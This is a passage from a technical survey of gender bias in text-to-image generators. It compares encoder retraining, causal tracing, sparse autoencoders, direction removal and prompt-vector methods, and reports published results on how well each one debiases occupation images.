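When the prompt stated a gender, at least 99 of the 100 images matched it. CLIP therefore associates these occupations with a gender, but the counts do not estimate the gender odds it passes to a generator. Inversion searches for the image that best matches the prompt, so a slight association with women could produce 100 women out of 100. The classifier is also a CLIP model and may label an ambiguous figure in scrubs as a woman. Kazemi and colleagues warn that behaviour found by inversion may not appear when CLIP is used in other ways. Inversion also depends on CLIP's image encoder, which Stable Diffusion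 does not use to process a prompt.

### Retraining only the encoder

A more direct test is to change the text encoder and keep the denoiser fixed. *LightFair* (2025) does this with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. It generates images from prompts that state a gender, such as "male nurse" and "female nurse", and averages their CLIP image vectors to get one centre per gender. It then adjusts the text encoder until the vector for the gender-neutral prompt is equally far from both centres. If that vector starts 0.70 from the women's centre and 0.76 from the men's, the main loss term is 0.03, half the difference between the two distances. Other terms equalise image quality between the genders and limit how far the text vectors drift from the images.

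The bias score, Bias-O, falls as the shares of men and women become more equal.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5, before → after | Stable Diffusion 2.1, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One person with an occupation | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.33 |
| Two people with the same occupation | 0.35 → 0.13 | 0.65 → 0.54 |
| Three people with the same occupation | 0.46 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.62 |

If Bias-O is the difference between the two shares, the first row means the majority gender's share fell from about 87% to 65% in version 1.5 and from about 93% to 67% in version 2.1. SAE Debias, which edits one token state, lowered the skew of these generators by 1.3 and 0.5 points. The prompts and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the encoder influences gender far more than the SAE edit's results show. Retraining changes the states at all positions, including the EOS and padding states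 that the SAE edit does not edit.

The effect was weaker for 30 occupation prompts without a fixed template, where the score in version 1.5 fell from 0.61 to 0.48.

The experiment shows that the encoder can shift gender, but not that it caused the original imbalance. If the token state of "nurse" identified the occupation and contained nothing about gender, a denoiser trained mostly on pictures of female nurses would still draw women. A retrained encoder could correct this by shifting the token state towards men, much as adding the word "male" to the prompt does.

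*LightFair* argues that the text encoder introduces the bias and the U-Net amplifies it. As part of its evidence, it compares 80 occupations, with 500 images each. Occupations whose text vectors lay closer to one gender's centre also tended to produce sets of images with a greater gender imbalance. This confirms that the encoder's output contains information about the genders associated with occupations. But CLIP, the encoder, and the U-Net both learned from captioned images, so each could have acquired the same association separately.

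The evidence for amplification is weaker. It comes from comparing differences between text vectors with differences between image vectors for six occupations, and a difference of 0.02 may not mean the same thing in both. A theorem in the paper shows that equal distances correspond to equal odds, but it assumes that the probability of each gender depends in a particular way on its distance from the text vector. The scores of about 0.3 that remain after training suggest that distance is only a rough guide to the odds.

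### Causal tracing in the text encoder

Unlike retraining, which alters many parts of the encoder together, causal tracing tests them one at a time. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

1. Run the generator on a caption such as "airplane in the style of Van Gogh" and save the output of every encoder layer at every token.
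2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent "Van Gogh" at the encoder's input. The image no longer has the right style.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace one layer's output at one token with the saved output from the clean run. The layers above then compute their results from the mixture.
4. Measure with CLIP how well the new image fits the caption. If the fit returns, the restored state was enough to recover the content.

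Basu and colleagues used human judgements of images from ten prompts per attribute to set the CLIP score that counted as a recovery. CLIP's text encoder has twelve blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small feed-forward network. Only the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject passed the test for all the attributes.

Basu and colleagues tested objects, artistic style, colour and the actions of animals, but not gender or occupation. They also wrote captions for viewpoint and number but gave these little weight, because the unmodified generator often got them wrong.

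They then edited the output matrix of that first self-attention layer so that, for instance, "Van Gogh" was processed like "painting". This removed the style, whereas the same edit in any of the eleven later self-attention layers had almost no effect. In one example that comes close to implied gender, a prompt about the British monarch produced the Queen before the edit and Charles after it. An edit to the first layer can therefore change who a title implies, including that person's apparent gender. But this edit replaced one known individual with another, which is easier than changing the mix of men and women shown for an occupation.

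The measure would need to change for occupations. If a researcher corrupts "nurse" and then restores one state, a higher CLIP score shows that the image depicts a nurse again, but not whether the nurse is a woman. The researcher would have to generate many images from each restored state and count the women. Restoring the occupation and restoring the usual share of women might require different states.

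Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, found that the edit by Basu and colleagues worked well for styles and objects but not for nudity. It reduced the share of images with nudity on one set of prompts from 24.8% to 7.1%, but also lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 0.310 to 0.273. Pushing the first block's output towards random vectors reduced the share of images with nudity to 0.75%, but lowered the CLIP score much further, to 0.187.

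Lee and colleagues therefore train only the first block's weights, using the last block's output as the training target. On a wider set of prompts, this reduced the share of images containing nudity from 17.8% to 0.66%, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.306. They also tried other blocks' outputs as targets. Those from early blocks erased the concept more strongly but damaged other content, and the last block gave the best balance. Their explanation, based on earlier work, is that the first layers hold a loose collection of concepts that later layers combine into a coherent meaning. This study did not test gender either.

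### What tracing means for autoencoders near the end

Most SAEs for text encoders are placed near the last layer, which is reasonable even if the important state is in the first layer. The denoiser receives only the encoder's output, so anything from the prompt that affects the image must still be present in that output.

Tracing finds a state that is sufficient on its own when every other state comes from a corrupted run. This test favours the first self-attention layer, because all the later layers can use its repaired state to rebuild the EOS and padding states. By the time a later layer runs, the noise has already spread to those positions, and repairing one output may not be enough. A late layer can therefore fail the test even if it contains the concept across many positions.

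This makes editing a single token near the end less promising than training an SAE there. It also fits Kim and Ghadiyaram's success in steering violence at late layers, because they added a vector at every position and so did not need later layers to spread the edit.

An SAE on an early layer would still be worth training for comparison. If early layers keep concepts more separate, "female" and "nurse" might have their own features there but share a single "female nurse" feature in the final layer. Causal tracing can identify a layer but not the features within it, because it restores the layer's whole output at a token, which may contain hundreds of features.

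### Gender features inside the denoiser

P2, a face generator that takes no text, produces roughly three men for every seven women, so a gender imbalance does not require a text encoder. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the features responsible in P2 and in Stable Diffusion. They searched the bottleneck of the U-Net, the middle layer where the image representation has its lowest resolution.

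1. They trained an SAE on bottleneck states from generated images, with 32 active features out of 4,096 for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. The same SAE covers every denoising step.
2. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the bottleneck states.
3. They scored each feature by its contribution to the classifier's output and selected the 30 highest.
4. They multiplied the selected features by a constant, usually 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, and added only the resulting change to the original state. The SAE's reconstruction error therefore could not affect the image.

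The score in step 3 is

*Sᵢ* = (*sᵢ* − *sᵢ′*) × average of ∂*F*/∂*sᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is the feature's value, *sᵢ′* is a baseline such as zero, and *F* is the classifier's probability for one gender. The average runs over a path on which all features rise together from their baselines to their actual values. If *F* rises by 0.1 for each unit of a feature along the whole path, and the feature goes from 0 to 2, its score is 0.2.

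Shi and colleagues measure bias as the distance between the actual proportions and an even split. For two genders, this is √2 times the amount by which the majority's share exceeds 50%. They tested Stable Diffusion on doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 images per occupation. The gender score fell from 0.564 to 0.046, so the majority's average share fell from about 90% to 53%. For three age groups, the score fell from 0.752 to 0.049.

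The even split is partly the researchers' choice. According to the supplement to *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, the method randomly chooses which group's features to strengthen in Stable Diffusion. The result shows that strengthening the selected features can reliably change a figure's gender, but not that these features are the original source of the imbalance.

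The controls, which used only P2, vary both what is edited and how it is selected:

| What the edit changes | Selection rule | Bias score | Majority share | Similarity to the original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | 0.226 | 66% | not applicable |
| neurons | highest activation | 0.190 | 63% | 0.806 |
| SAE features | highest activation | 0.303 | 71% | 0.939 |
| neurons | effect on the gender classifier | 0.072 | 55% | 0.860 |
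| SAE features | effect on the gender classifier | 0.002 | 50% | 0.948 |

Strengthening the most active SAE features made the imbalance worse, so a general disturbance of the features does not explain the success of the method in the last row. This is better evidence than the random-feature control for CLIP's image encoder, where random features did almost as well as the gender features. Selection by the classifier accounts for most of the improvement in balance, and the SAE mainly helps preserve the rest of the image. However, a method that adds one learned dense vector, with no SAE, did equally well on P2 (bias score 0.003) but much worse on Stable Diffusion (0.408).

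Gender is spread across several features. In P2, editing 10, 20 or 30 of them gave nearly the same balance (scores of 0.003, 0.001 and 0.002), and Shi and colleagues did not report results for fewer than ten. They found individual features for short hair and moustaches, and a "side pose" feature that affected both gender and age. They call gender a compound concept and do not expect one feature to represent it fully.

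The bottleneck may also hold only part of the information about gender. Basu and colleagues traced the U-Net's 70 layers and found that many could restore an image's content, but which ones did so depended on the attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects. They did not trace gender, but it would be surprising if only one layer held it.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, searched the denoiser for features that are rare within the images of one prompt. They train a Matryoshka SAE and rank its features by

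*s* = *d* × (1 − *ν*)

where *ν* is the share of images in which the feature is active, and *d* measures how much those images differ from the average image for the prompt. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature with *ν* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.8 scores 0.72, while an equally distinctive feature with *ν* = 0.9 scores only 0.08.

For a prompt about a doctor, SDXL had a high-ranking feature for female doctors. FLUX.1-schnell, a faster version of FLUX, had one for female doctors with curly or Afro-textured hair. Because the prompt is fixed, the text encoder's output is the same for every image. The starting noise and how the denoiser processes it must therefore explain why a "female doctor" feature fires in some images and not in others.

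This evidence supports only limited conclusions about localisation. With an SAE trained on images of doctors, we cannot tell whether a feature represents women in general or only female doctors. The FLUX feature also includes hair. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues name a feature based on the images that activate it most. They produce more of a rare attribute by rewriting the prompt rather than changing the feature, so they do not test whether the feature controls gender.

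### How the prompt and the noise combine

These findings are consistent with each other if the prompt pushes each image towards one gender and the noise adds a random push. In a simple model, *a* is the push from the prompt, *n* is the push from the noise and follows a standard normal distribution, and the generator draws a woman if *a* + *n* is above zero. With *a* = 1.28, 90% of the figures are women, but the prompt alone does not determine the gender of any single figure.

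The model also helps explain why the same edit can have such different effects on different occupations. Suppose an edit to the encoder lowers *a* by 0.5:

| Women before the edit | *a* before | *a* after | Women after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% |

An edit that reverses the gender majority in one occupation barely changes the gender ratio in another. If 99% of generated nurses are women before the edit, a small change in that share does not prove that the edit missed the gender information, because the edit may only have been too weak.

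In this model, *a* depends on both the token states and how the denoiser responds to them. A slight gender difference in the token states could produce a large *a* if the denoiser is very sensitive to it. The denoiser could also have learned that nurses are usually women, and produce all of *a* once it recognises the occupation. To separate these cases, a researcher could remove all readable gender information from every token state of a neutral nurse prompt, keep the occupation intact, and count the women in the images again. If the share of women stayed near 99%, most of *a* would come from the denoiser's own association between nursing and women.

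The prompt also loses its influence as the image forms. *LightFair* uses the original encoder for the first quarter of denoising, then switches to the retrained one. Switching much later left the bias about as high as it was without retraining, even though gender was still hard to see in the image 30% of the way through. The outcome probably becomes hard to reverse somewhere in the middle. *LightFair* explains the timing by classing gender as fine detail, which appears later than coarse structure. But hair length and body outline are fairly coarse, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

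Features in the denoiser may settle even earlier. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four of the eleven blocks through which text enters the U-Net of SDXL Turbo. The active features changed quickly in the early steps, then overlapped strongly from one step to the next. Although trained on single-step generation, the SAEs also worked in SDXL's 20-step process. Surkov and colleagues did not track gender. Doing so would show when a feature begins to predict the person's gender in the final image, possibly well before a viewer could see it.

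### Editing one encoder when there are several

In newer generators, the push can come from more than one text encoder. Suppose two encoders each contribute half of *a* in the simple model, where the share of women is 90%. Removing one contribution lowers *a* from 1.28 to 0.64 and the share of women to 74%. If the original share is 99%, it falls to 88%. So an edit could remove all the gender information from one encoder and have only a modest effect on the images.

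The encoders' contributions need not simply add together. Stable Diffusion 3 can run with only some of its text encoders, so if one loses its gender information, the denoiser may rely on the others. This redundancy may be one reason Olson and colleagues found Stable Diffusion 3.5 harder to steer.

Lee and colleagues tested this directly with nudity. They edited a CLIP encoder for Stable Diffusion, then put it into FLUX without changing T5 or the denoiser. On a set of adversarial prompts, designed to get past safeguards, the share of images with nudity fell from 88.4% to 37.9%. On user prompts, it fell only from 4.5% to 3.2%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions did not change.

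The large effect on adversarial prompts is surprising, since CLIP gives FLUX only one vector for the whole prompt. These prompts may depend on CLIP more than ordinary ones do. The smaller effect on user prompts probably better predicts the result for a plain prompt about a nurse. Editing the encoder and the denoiser together worked much better than either edit alone. EraseAnything, a method that retrains the denoiser, left nudity in 29.5% of the images from the same adversarial prompts, and adding the edited CLIP encoder reduced this to 3.2%.

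The swap was possible because FLUX uses the same CLIP encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDXL uses it too, but Vandewiele and colleagues found that nearly all surgeons were men in SDXL's images and only a minority were in FLUX.1's, so a gender association in the shared encoder cannot by itself determine the result. FLUX's T5 encoder, SDXL's second encoder and the two models' denoisers could all contribute to the difference. In generators with more than one text encoder, a concentration test has to cover all the encoders together, because a feature that holds all the gender information in CLIP may hold only a small part of what reaches the denoiser.

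## Sparse features compared with ordinary linear directions

Researchers can find a gender direction without an SAE by subtracting the average vector for women from the average for men, or by training a linear probe to predict gender and using its weights as the direction. SAE Debias adds almost the same vector as the difference of averages, so it is unclear what the sparse code contributes. An SAE would be more useful than these simpler methods if it represented gender with a few features that a researcher could remove or change separately.

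### Gender is spread over CLIP's coordinates

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP encodes gender in a few coordinates, the individual numbers in its output vectors. They were checking the assumptions behind SFID, Jung and colleagues' method, which replaces the coordinates most predictive of gender with neutral values.

One study encoded face photographs from FairFace with the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32, which turns each photograph into a vector of 512 coordinates. It trained a separate random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) for each of gender, race and age, and listed the 100 coordinates that each forest relied on most. Two random lists of 100 would share 100 × 100 / 512 ≈ 19.5 coordinates on average.

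| Attributes | Coordinates on both lists | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and race | 37 | 19.5 |
| Gender and age | 31 | 19.5 |
| Race and age | 20 | 19.5 |

Gender and race overlap at about twice the chance level, but race and age overlap no more than chance would predict. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap among these attributes as severe entanglement.

They then repeated the search for gender on FACET, a dataset of photographs of people in 52 occupations. Of the top 50 coordinates for gender in FairFace, 24 were also in the top 50 for FACET. That is about five times the 4.9 expected by chance, so CLIP partly uses the same coordinates in both datasets. A method that always replaces the 50 found in FairFace would miss about half of the top 50 for FACET.

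Replacing coordinates also removed very little information about gender. After SFID replaced the 100 coordinates most predictive of gender, a newly trained linear probe classified gender with 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% before.

Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments on image vectors and raw coordinates, and did not probe SAE features or the token states of a text encoder. Their finding may not apply to SAE features, which are directions that can combine many coordinates. Suppose gender lies along one direction that draws equally on all 512 coordinates, each with the same amount of independent noise. Replacing 100 coordinates would reduce the separation between men and women by a factor of √(412/512) = 0.90, and a probe with 94.7% accuracy would still reach about 92.6%. Removing that direction would reduce the probe's accuracy to 50%. One feature can therefore capture a concept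 that is spread over hundreds of coordinates.

### Removing one direction after another

Zhao and colleagues also removed learned directions, which is more similar to removing features. They used iterative null-space projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020).

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors *x*, and take its weights *w*.
2. Remove the part of every vector that lies along *w*: *x*′ = *Px*, where *P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ / (*w*ᵀ*w*) and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
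3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a classifier does no better than chance or the researcher decides to stop.

Each round projects the vectors onto the null space of a classifier, which is the set of directions that do not affect its output. After *m* rounds, the complete edit is the product of these projections, *P_m* … *P*₂*P*₁.

Zhao and colleagues add one step. They collect the removed directions as the rows of a matrix *U*, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and compute

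*x*″ = *x* − *U*ᵀ*Ux* + *U*ᵀ*Ux̄*

Here *x̄* is the average of the vectors whose gender a classifier was least sure about. The last term gives every vector the same neutral value along the removed directions, so it cannot reveal anyone's gender.

The table shows the accuracy of new linear probes after each edit for gender.

| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
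| Replace 100 coordinates | 94.0% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| Remove 1 direction | 92.9% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Remove 5 directions | 67.7% | 71.5% | 60.1% |
| Remove 10 directions | 59.3% | 71.5% | 59.8% |

Removing ten gender directions hardly affected the accuracy for race or age, but removing ten race directions lowered the accuracy for gender to 68.3%. Removing ten age directions lowered it to 55.5%, a larger drop than removing the ten gender directions caused. The counts may not be comparable, because a classifier for nine age groups can supply several directions per round.

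Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP distributes gender over several directions. If so, no single feature could hold most of it.

### What the number of directions means

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a later reason to doubt this conclusion. It shows that the number of erasure rounds depends on the coordinates a network happens to use to represent information. Jin, Dong and colleagues criticise a study of video models, but their argument applies equally to CLIP.

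A small example based on their proof shows the problem. Let *s* be a gender signal, positive for women and negative for men, and let *n* be an unrelated signal of the same size, such as the setting. Suppose the network stores them as the vector (*s* + *n*, *n*). The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to recover *s*, so its weights are (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the direction (1, 1), and the vector's dot product with (1, 1) is *s* + 2*n*, which still depends on gender. If both signals are normally distributed, a new classifier can predict gender from this with about 65% accuracy, so the procedure needs a second round. One round would have been enough if the network had stored the signals as (*s*, *n*).

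Removing one direction is enough in both cases if the researcher chooses a different one. The averages for women and men differ only in the first number, because *n* has the same average for both groups. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves only *n*, and accuracy falls to 50%.

This works for any label with two categories. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states that linear predictors can extract no useful information about the label if, and only if, the two groups have equal averages. Removing the direction between the averages makes them equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word vectors. Removing this direction once hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the similarities between other words less. But the 35 rounds did better on a test of stereotyped associations between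 words, so hiding a label from a classifier does not remove everything related to it.

The ten directions in CLIP are therefore weak evidence that gender is spread out, and one direction that hides gender is equally weak evidence that it is concentrated. Such a direction exists even for an arbitrary label, such as "nurse or plumber" versus all other occupations. Localisation depends on whether an SAE learns that direction as a feature without being given the label.

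### How to test a gender feature

An SAE feature has the right form for this task because it has one vector to measure a signal, its encoder row, and another to subtract it along, its decoder column. *LEACE* (2023) derives the linear edit that hides a label with the smallest average change to the vectors. In the example, this edit measures gender with the weights (1, −1) and subtracts the result along (1, 0). This turns (*s* + *n*, *n*) into (*n*, *n*), which removes the gender signal completely and leaves the rest in place. If a feature's encoder row were (1, −1) and its decoder column (1, 0), removing the feature would have the same effect as this optimal edit wherever the feature fires.

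The condition about firing matters because feature values cannot be negative. A "female" feature would fire only when the gender signal *s* is positive. Removing it would set *s* to zero for women but leave it negative for men, so a new probe could still separate the two groups perfectly. The researcher would also have to remove a "male" feature.

The concentration test would therefore use prompts that balance men and women within each occupation. The researcher would remove each candidate gender feature in turn and train a new gender probe each time, then remove the features in pairs and in growing groups, since two features with the same information could each seem unimportant when removed alone. The LEACE edit would show how far the probe's accuracy can fall. Gender would pass the test if removing one female and one male feature brought the accuracy close to the LEACE result on occupations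 not used to select those features, and fail if this took hundreds of features.

A linear probe would not be enough on its own. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover a label that no linear predictor can. The denoiser is also nonlinear, so it could respond to gender information that a linear probe cannot detect.

### Effects on generated images

Zhao and colleagues also tested their edit, removing five directions, in SDXL and in CoDi, a generator that works with several kinds of media. They used 83 occupations, ten images per prompt and the same measures of skew and mismatch as the SAE Debias evaluation.

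| Method | SDXL skew | SDXL composite mismatch | CoDi skew | CoDi composite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83.25 | 4.42 | 84.94 | 6.85 |
| SFID (replaces coordinates) | 81.57 | 1.74 | 82.77 | 5.38 |
| Five directions removed | 78.66 | 1.67 | 81.20 | 5.26 |

The 4.6-point fall in SDXL corresponds to 38 of 830 images, or 22% of the excess over what fair coin flips would give. The fall is about three times the estimated standard error for a difference between two runs, so it is probably real. The advantage over SFID is less certain, at 2.9 points in SDXL and 1.6 in CoDi.

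SFID left gender almost fully readable in the image vectors, while removing five directions made it much harder to read. Yet the two methods' effects were fairly similar on generated images and even more similar on image search. In searches with CLIP ViT-B/32, SFID lowered the gender imbalance from 0.172 to 0.074 and removing five directions lowered it to 0.070, with standard deviations of about 0.06. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much an edit will change a system's output.

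The published figures are not enough to rank SAE Debias against the five-direction edit. In SDXL, the two removed similar shares of the excess skew (19% and 22%), but Wu and colleagues started from a much higher baseline. Removing five directions reduced mismatches, whereas SAE Debias increased them and made the images worse. However, Zhao and colleagues do not report image quality for this test, so their edit might have caused similar damage. They also replace the original encoder with a debiased one instead of editing one token state.

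### Adding a gender vector to the prompt

The largest changes in gender balance come from methods that add gender to a prompt. *Embedding Arithmetic* encodes prompts for ten occupations with and without "male" or "female", and averages the differences to get one vector per gender. For each image, it chooses one of these vectors at random and adds it to CLIP's summary vector for the prompt. In FLUX.1, it leaves the T5 token states unchanged.

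The evaluation used 100 images for each of four occupations not used to build the vectors. It measured gender balance as entropy, from which one can estimate the share of the more common gender.

| Occupation | FLUX.1, before → after | Stable Diffusion 3.5, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 89% → 50–54% | 99% → 55–57% |
| Mechanic | 99% → 50–54% | 100% → 55–57% |
| Flight attendant | 92% → 55–57% | 100% → 92% |
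| Nurse | 100% → 63% | 100% → 75% |

The edit had little effect on the depicted occupation. Three models that answer questions about images scored whether each person had the stated occupation, and their average confidence fell by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. In FLUX.1, changing a single CLIP vector was enough to turn more than a third of the nurses into men, even though the T5 states were unchanged.

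The edit needed different strengths for different occupations. Carpenters in FLUX.1 switched from male to female at a strength of about 0.75, and nurses switched from female to male at about 1.5. At strengths above 3, the occupation became less recognisable.

These results show that a dense vector can control gender with few side effects on the occupation. The even gender balance comes from choosing a gender at random for each image, so it is not evidence that the vector removed the original association. Adding "male" or "female" to the prompt at random would work in much the same way.

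The same evaluation included DebiasVL, a method that uses a projection to make pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" more alike. In FLUX.1, it reduced the majority-gender share for mechanics from 99% to about 72%, but every nurse was still a woman. This could be because the link between nurses and women lies outside the directions that separate prompts specifying a man from prompts specifying a woman, or because it is in T5 or the denoiser.

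The male and female vectors were positively correlated. *Embedding Arithmetic* suggests that they share a component representing a human subject. Bărbălau and colleagues proposed the same explanation for SAE features that combine "human" with one gender, so such mixtures are not unique to SAEs.

### Projecting gender out of prompts

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, combine removal with random additions in Stable Diffusion 3. They encode prompts that state a gender and look for a matrix *P*, whose columns are the directions to keep, that minimises

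−Tr(*P*ᵀ*ΣP*) + *λ*‖*BP*‖²

*Σ* is the covariance matrix of the prompt vectors, so the first term rewards keeping directions along which prompts vary. The rows of *B* represent the average vectors of the gender groups, so the second term penalises keeping directions that carry group information. The weight *λ* balances the two terms. Fu and colleagues project both the token states and the summary vector onto the kept directions, then add a random amount of a gender direction to the summary vector to avoid figures that look like a blend of both genders.

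The evaluation used 12 images for each of 100 occupations. For two genders, the fairness score *F* corresponds to a skew of 1 − *F*/2. Choosing each image's gender by coin flip would give a skew of about 61%. Accuracy is a rescaled CLIP score, and MUSIQ is a model that predicts how people would rate an image's quality.

| Method | Fairness | Skew | Accuracy | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.167 | 92% | 0.785 | 0.574 |
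| SAL (removes directions related to gender) | 0.217 | 89% | 0.779 | 0.602 |
| SDID (adds a gender vector) | 0.507 | 75% | 0.776 | 0.553 |
| *FairImagen* | 0.560 | 72% | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Gender words in the prompt | 0.732 | 63% | 0.766 | 0.586 |

*FairImagen* removed about 65% of the excess skew, but its CLIP score fell slightly and its MUSIQ score fell by 6%. SAL, which only removes information, lowered the skew by three points. Fu and colleagues found that fairness rose with the amount of random gender they added, so the additions may account for much of the improvement.

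*FairImagen* also reports that its method still drew the Pope and a medieval blacksmith mostly as men, and counts this as an advantage because history justifies it. But the method has no information about which associations are justified, so the edit could just be too weak to overcome strong ones, which would be a drawback when the prompt is for a nurse.

Neither *FairImagen* nor *Embedding Arithmetic* tested an SAE method. Their reductions look much larger than those of SAE Debias, but they used newer generators and different occupations and gender-labelling programs. Fu and colleagues used DeepFace, which probably mistook many women for men in an audit of earlier Stable Diffusion models. On any measure of balance, random additions also have an advantage over a method that applies the same correction to every image. A fair comparison would run sparse and dense methods in the same generator.

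### Direct comparisons with simple baselines

The closest comparison is by Bărbălau and colleagues, who used CLIP's image vectors. The table gives the gender imbalance in retrieved celebrity photographs; lower values are better.

| Method | Uses an SAE | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | no | 0.114 |
| Remove SAE features chosen with a probe | yes | 0.260 |
| Remove one axis built from SAE features | yes | 0.079 |
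| OrthoProj, a projection of the text query | no | 0.071 |
| BendVLM, which adjusts each query | no | 0.019 |
| SAE axis and BendVLM together | yes | 0.010 |

On its own, the SAE axis was no better than the simple projection. Combined with BendVLM, it roughly halved the remaining imbalance, so it may have removed something that BendVLM did not. The OrthoProj figure comes from an earlier paper, and the methods differ in whether they edit the query, the images or both.

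Tests on language models are broader. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly using Gemma-2-9B. One kind used the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the two classes, and the other used the model's internal states directly. The SAE probes did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. They also gave no consistent advantage when there were few training examples, one class was rare, some labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts.

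One task was to recognise whether a historical figure was male. The best single feature fired on references to women, so a probe can identify men by the absence of that feature. A search for a "male" feature could therefore fail even when the SAE separates the genders well.

SAE features did have one advantage, on data with faulty labels. Kantamneni and colleagues estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On those sentences, a single SAE feature for ungrammatical text was more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. SAE features are learned without labels, so labelling errors cannot affect how they are learned. This could help where gender labels are unreliable.

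*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from SAE Debias, tested 500 concepts on two Gemma models. Its detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines whether the output contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
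|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The difference of averages beat the SAE on both detection and steering. Choosing the feature with labelled examples almost closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering. The linear probe had nearly the best detection score and the worst steering score of these methods, so a direction that detects gender well may still be poor at changing it.

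Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain part of the SAE's low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching the features of Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering still scored below prompting but came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*.

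This shows that some features control their concepts well. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each site, so they chose concepts that the SAE already represented clearly. A researcher studying gender has to start from that concept and may find no feature that matches it as closely.

### Using SAEs to discover concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because detection and steering start from a concept the researcher has already named. In their view, SAEs are most useful when the researcher doesn't know which concepts matter, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline. They don't rule out using SAEs with known concepts, and they cite some positive results.

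SAEs tend to do worse than other methods on known concepts because an SAE computes its code from the model's internal state. The code therefore cannot contain more information about a concept than the state does, and it usually contains less because reconstruction is imperfect. Prompting has an advantage for steering because developers train language models to follow instructions.

By this argument, an SAE is not the obvious tool for changing gender in images, since a researcher can name gender in advance and collect examples of it. It could be more useful for finding what else an encoder associates with an occupation. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs this way in fairness audits, to list unexpected concepts that influence a model's output. For a text encoder, these might include the ages, clothing or workplaces associated with female-dominated occupations.

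Discoveries made with SAE features also need to be compared with a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts: the AI texts ended with a full stop more often. They then found the same flaw with an ordinary classifier by looking at which tokens activated it most. They note that an SAE may still have an advantage, because it can separate the clues into features, while a classifier mixes them all in one direction. A researcher auditing occupations could test that advantage by changing each proposed feature and checking whether the images change as its label predicts.

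## Why the label on a feature can mislead

A feature's label, such as "female" or "nurse", is a guess by a researcher or a language model about what the feature represents. The guess can fit every example anyone inspects and still be wrong. Most of the evidence for this comes from SAEs on language models. There is less evidence from the text encoders of image generators, and it is mostly indirect.

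### Larger dictionaries split and merge features

Enlarging a dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One feature fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L", so neither detected every word starting with that letter. Hypothetically, a "female" feature could split into one for "woman" and one for "she". A researcher who found only the second and labelled it "female" would see no response to "a woman who works as a nurse".

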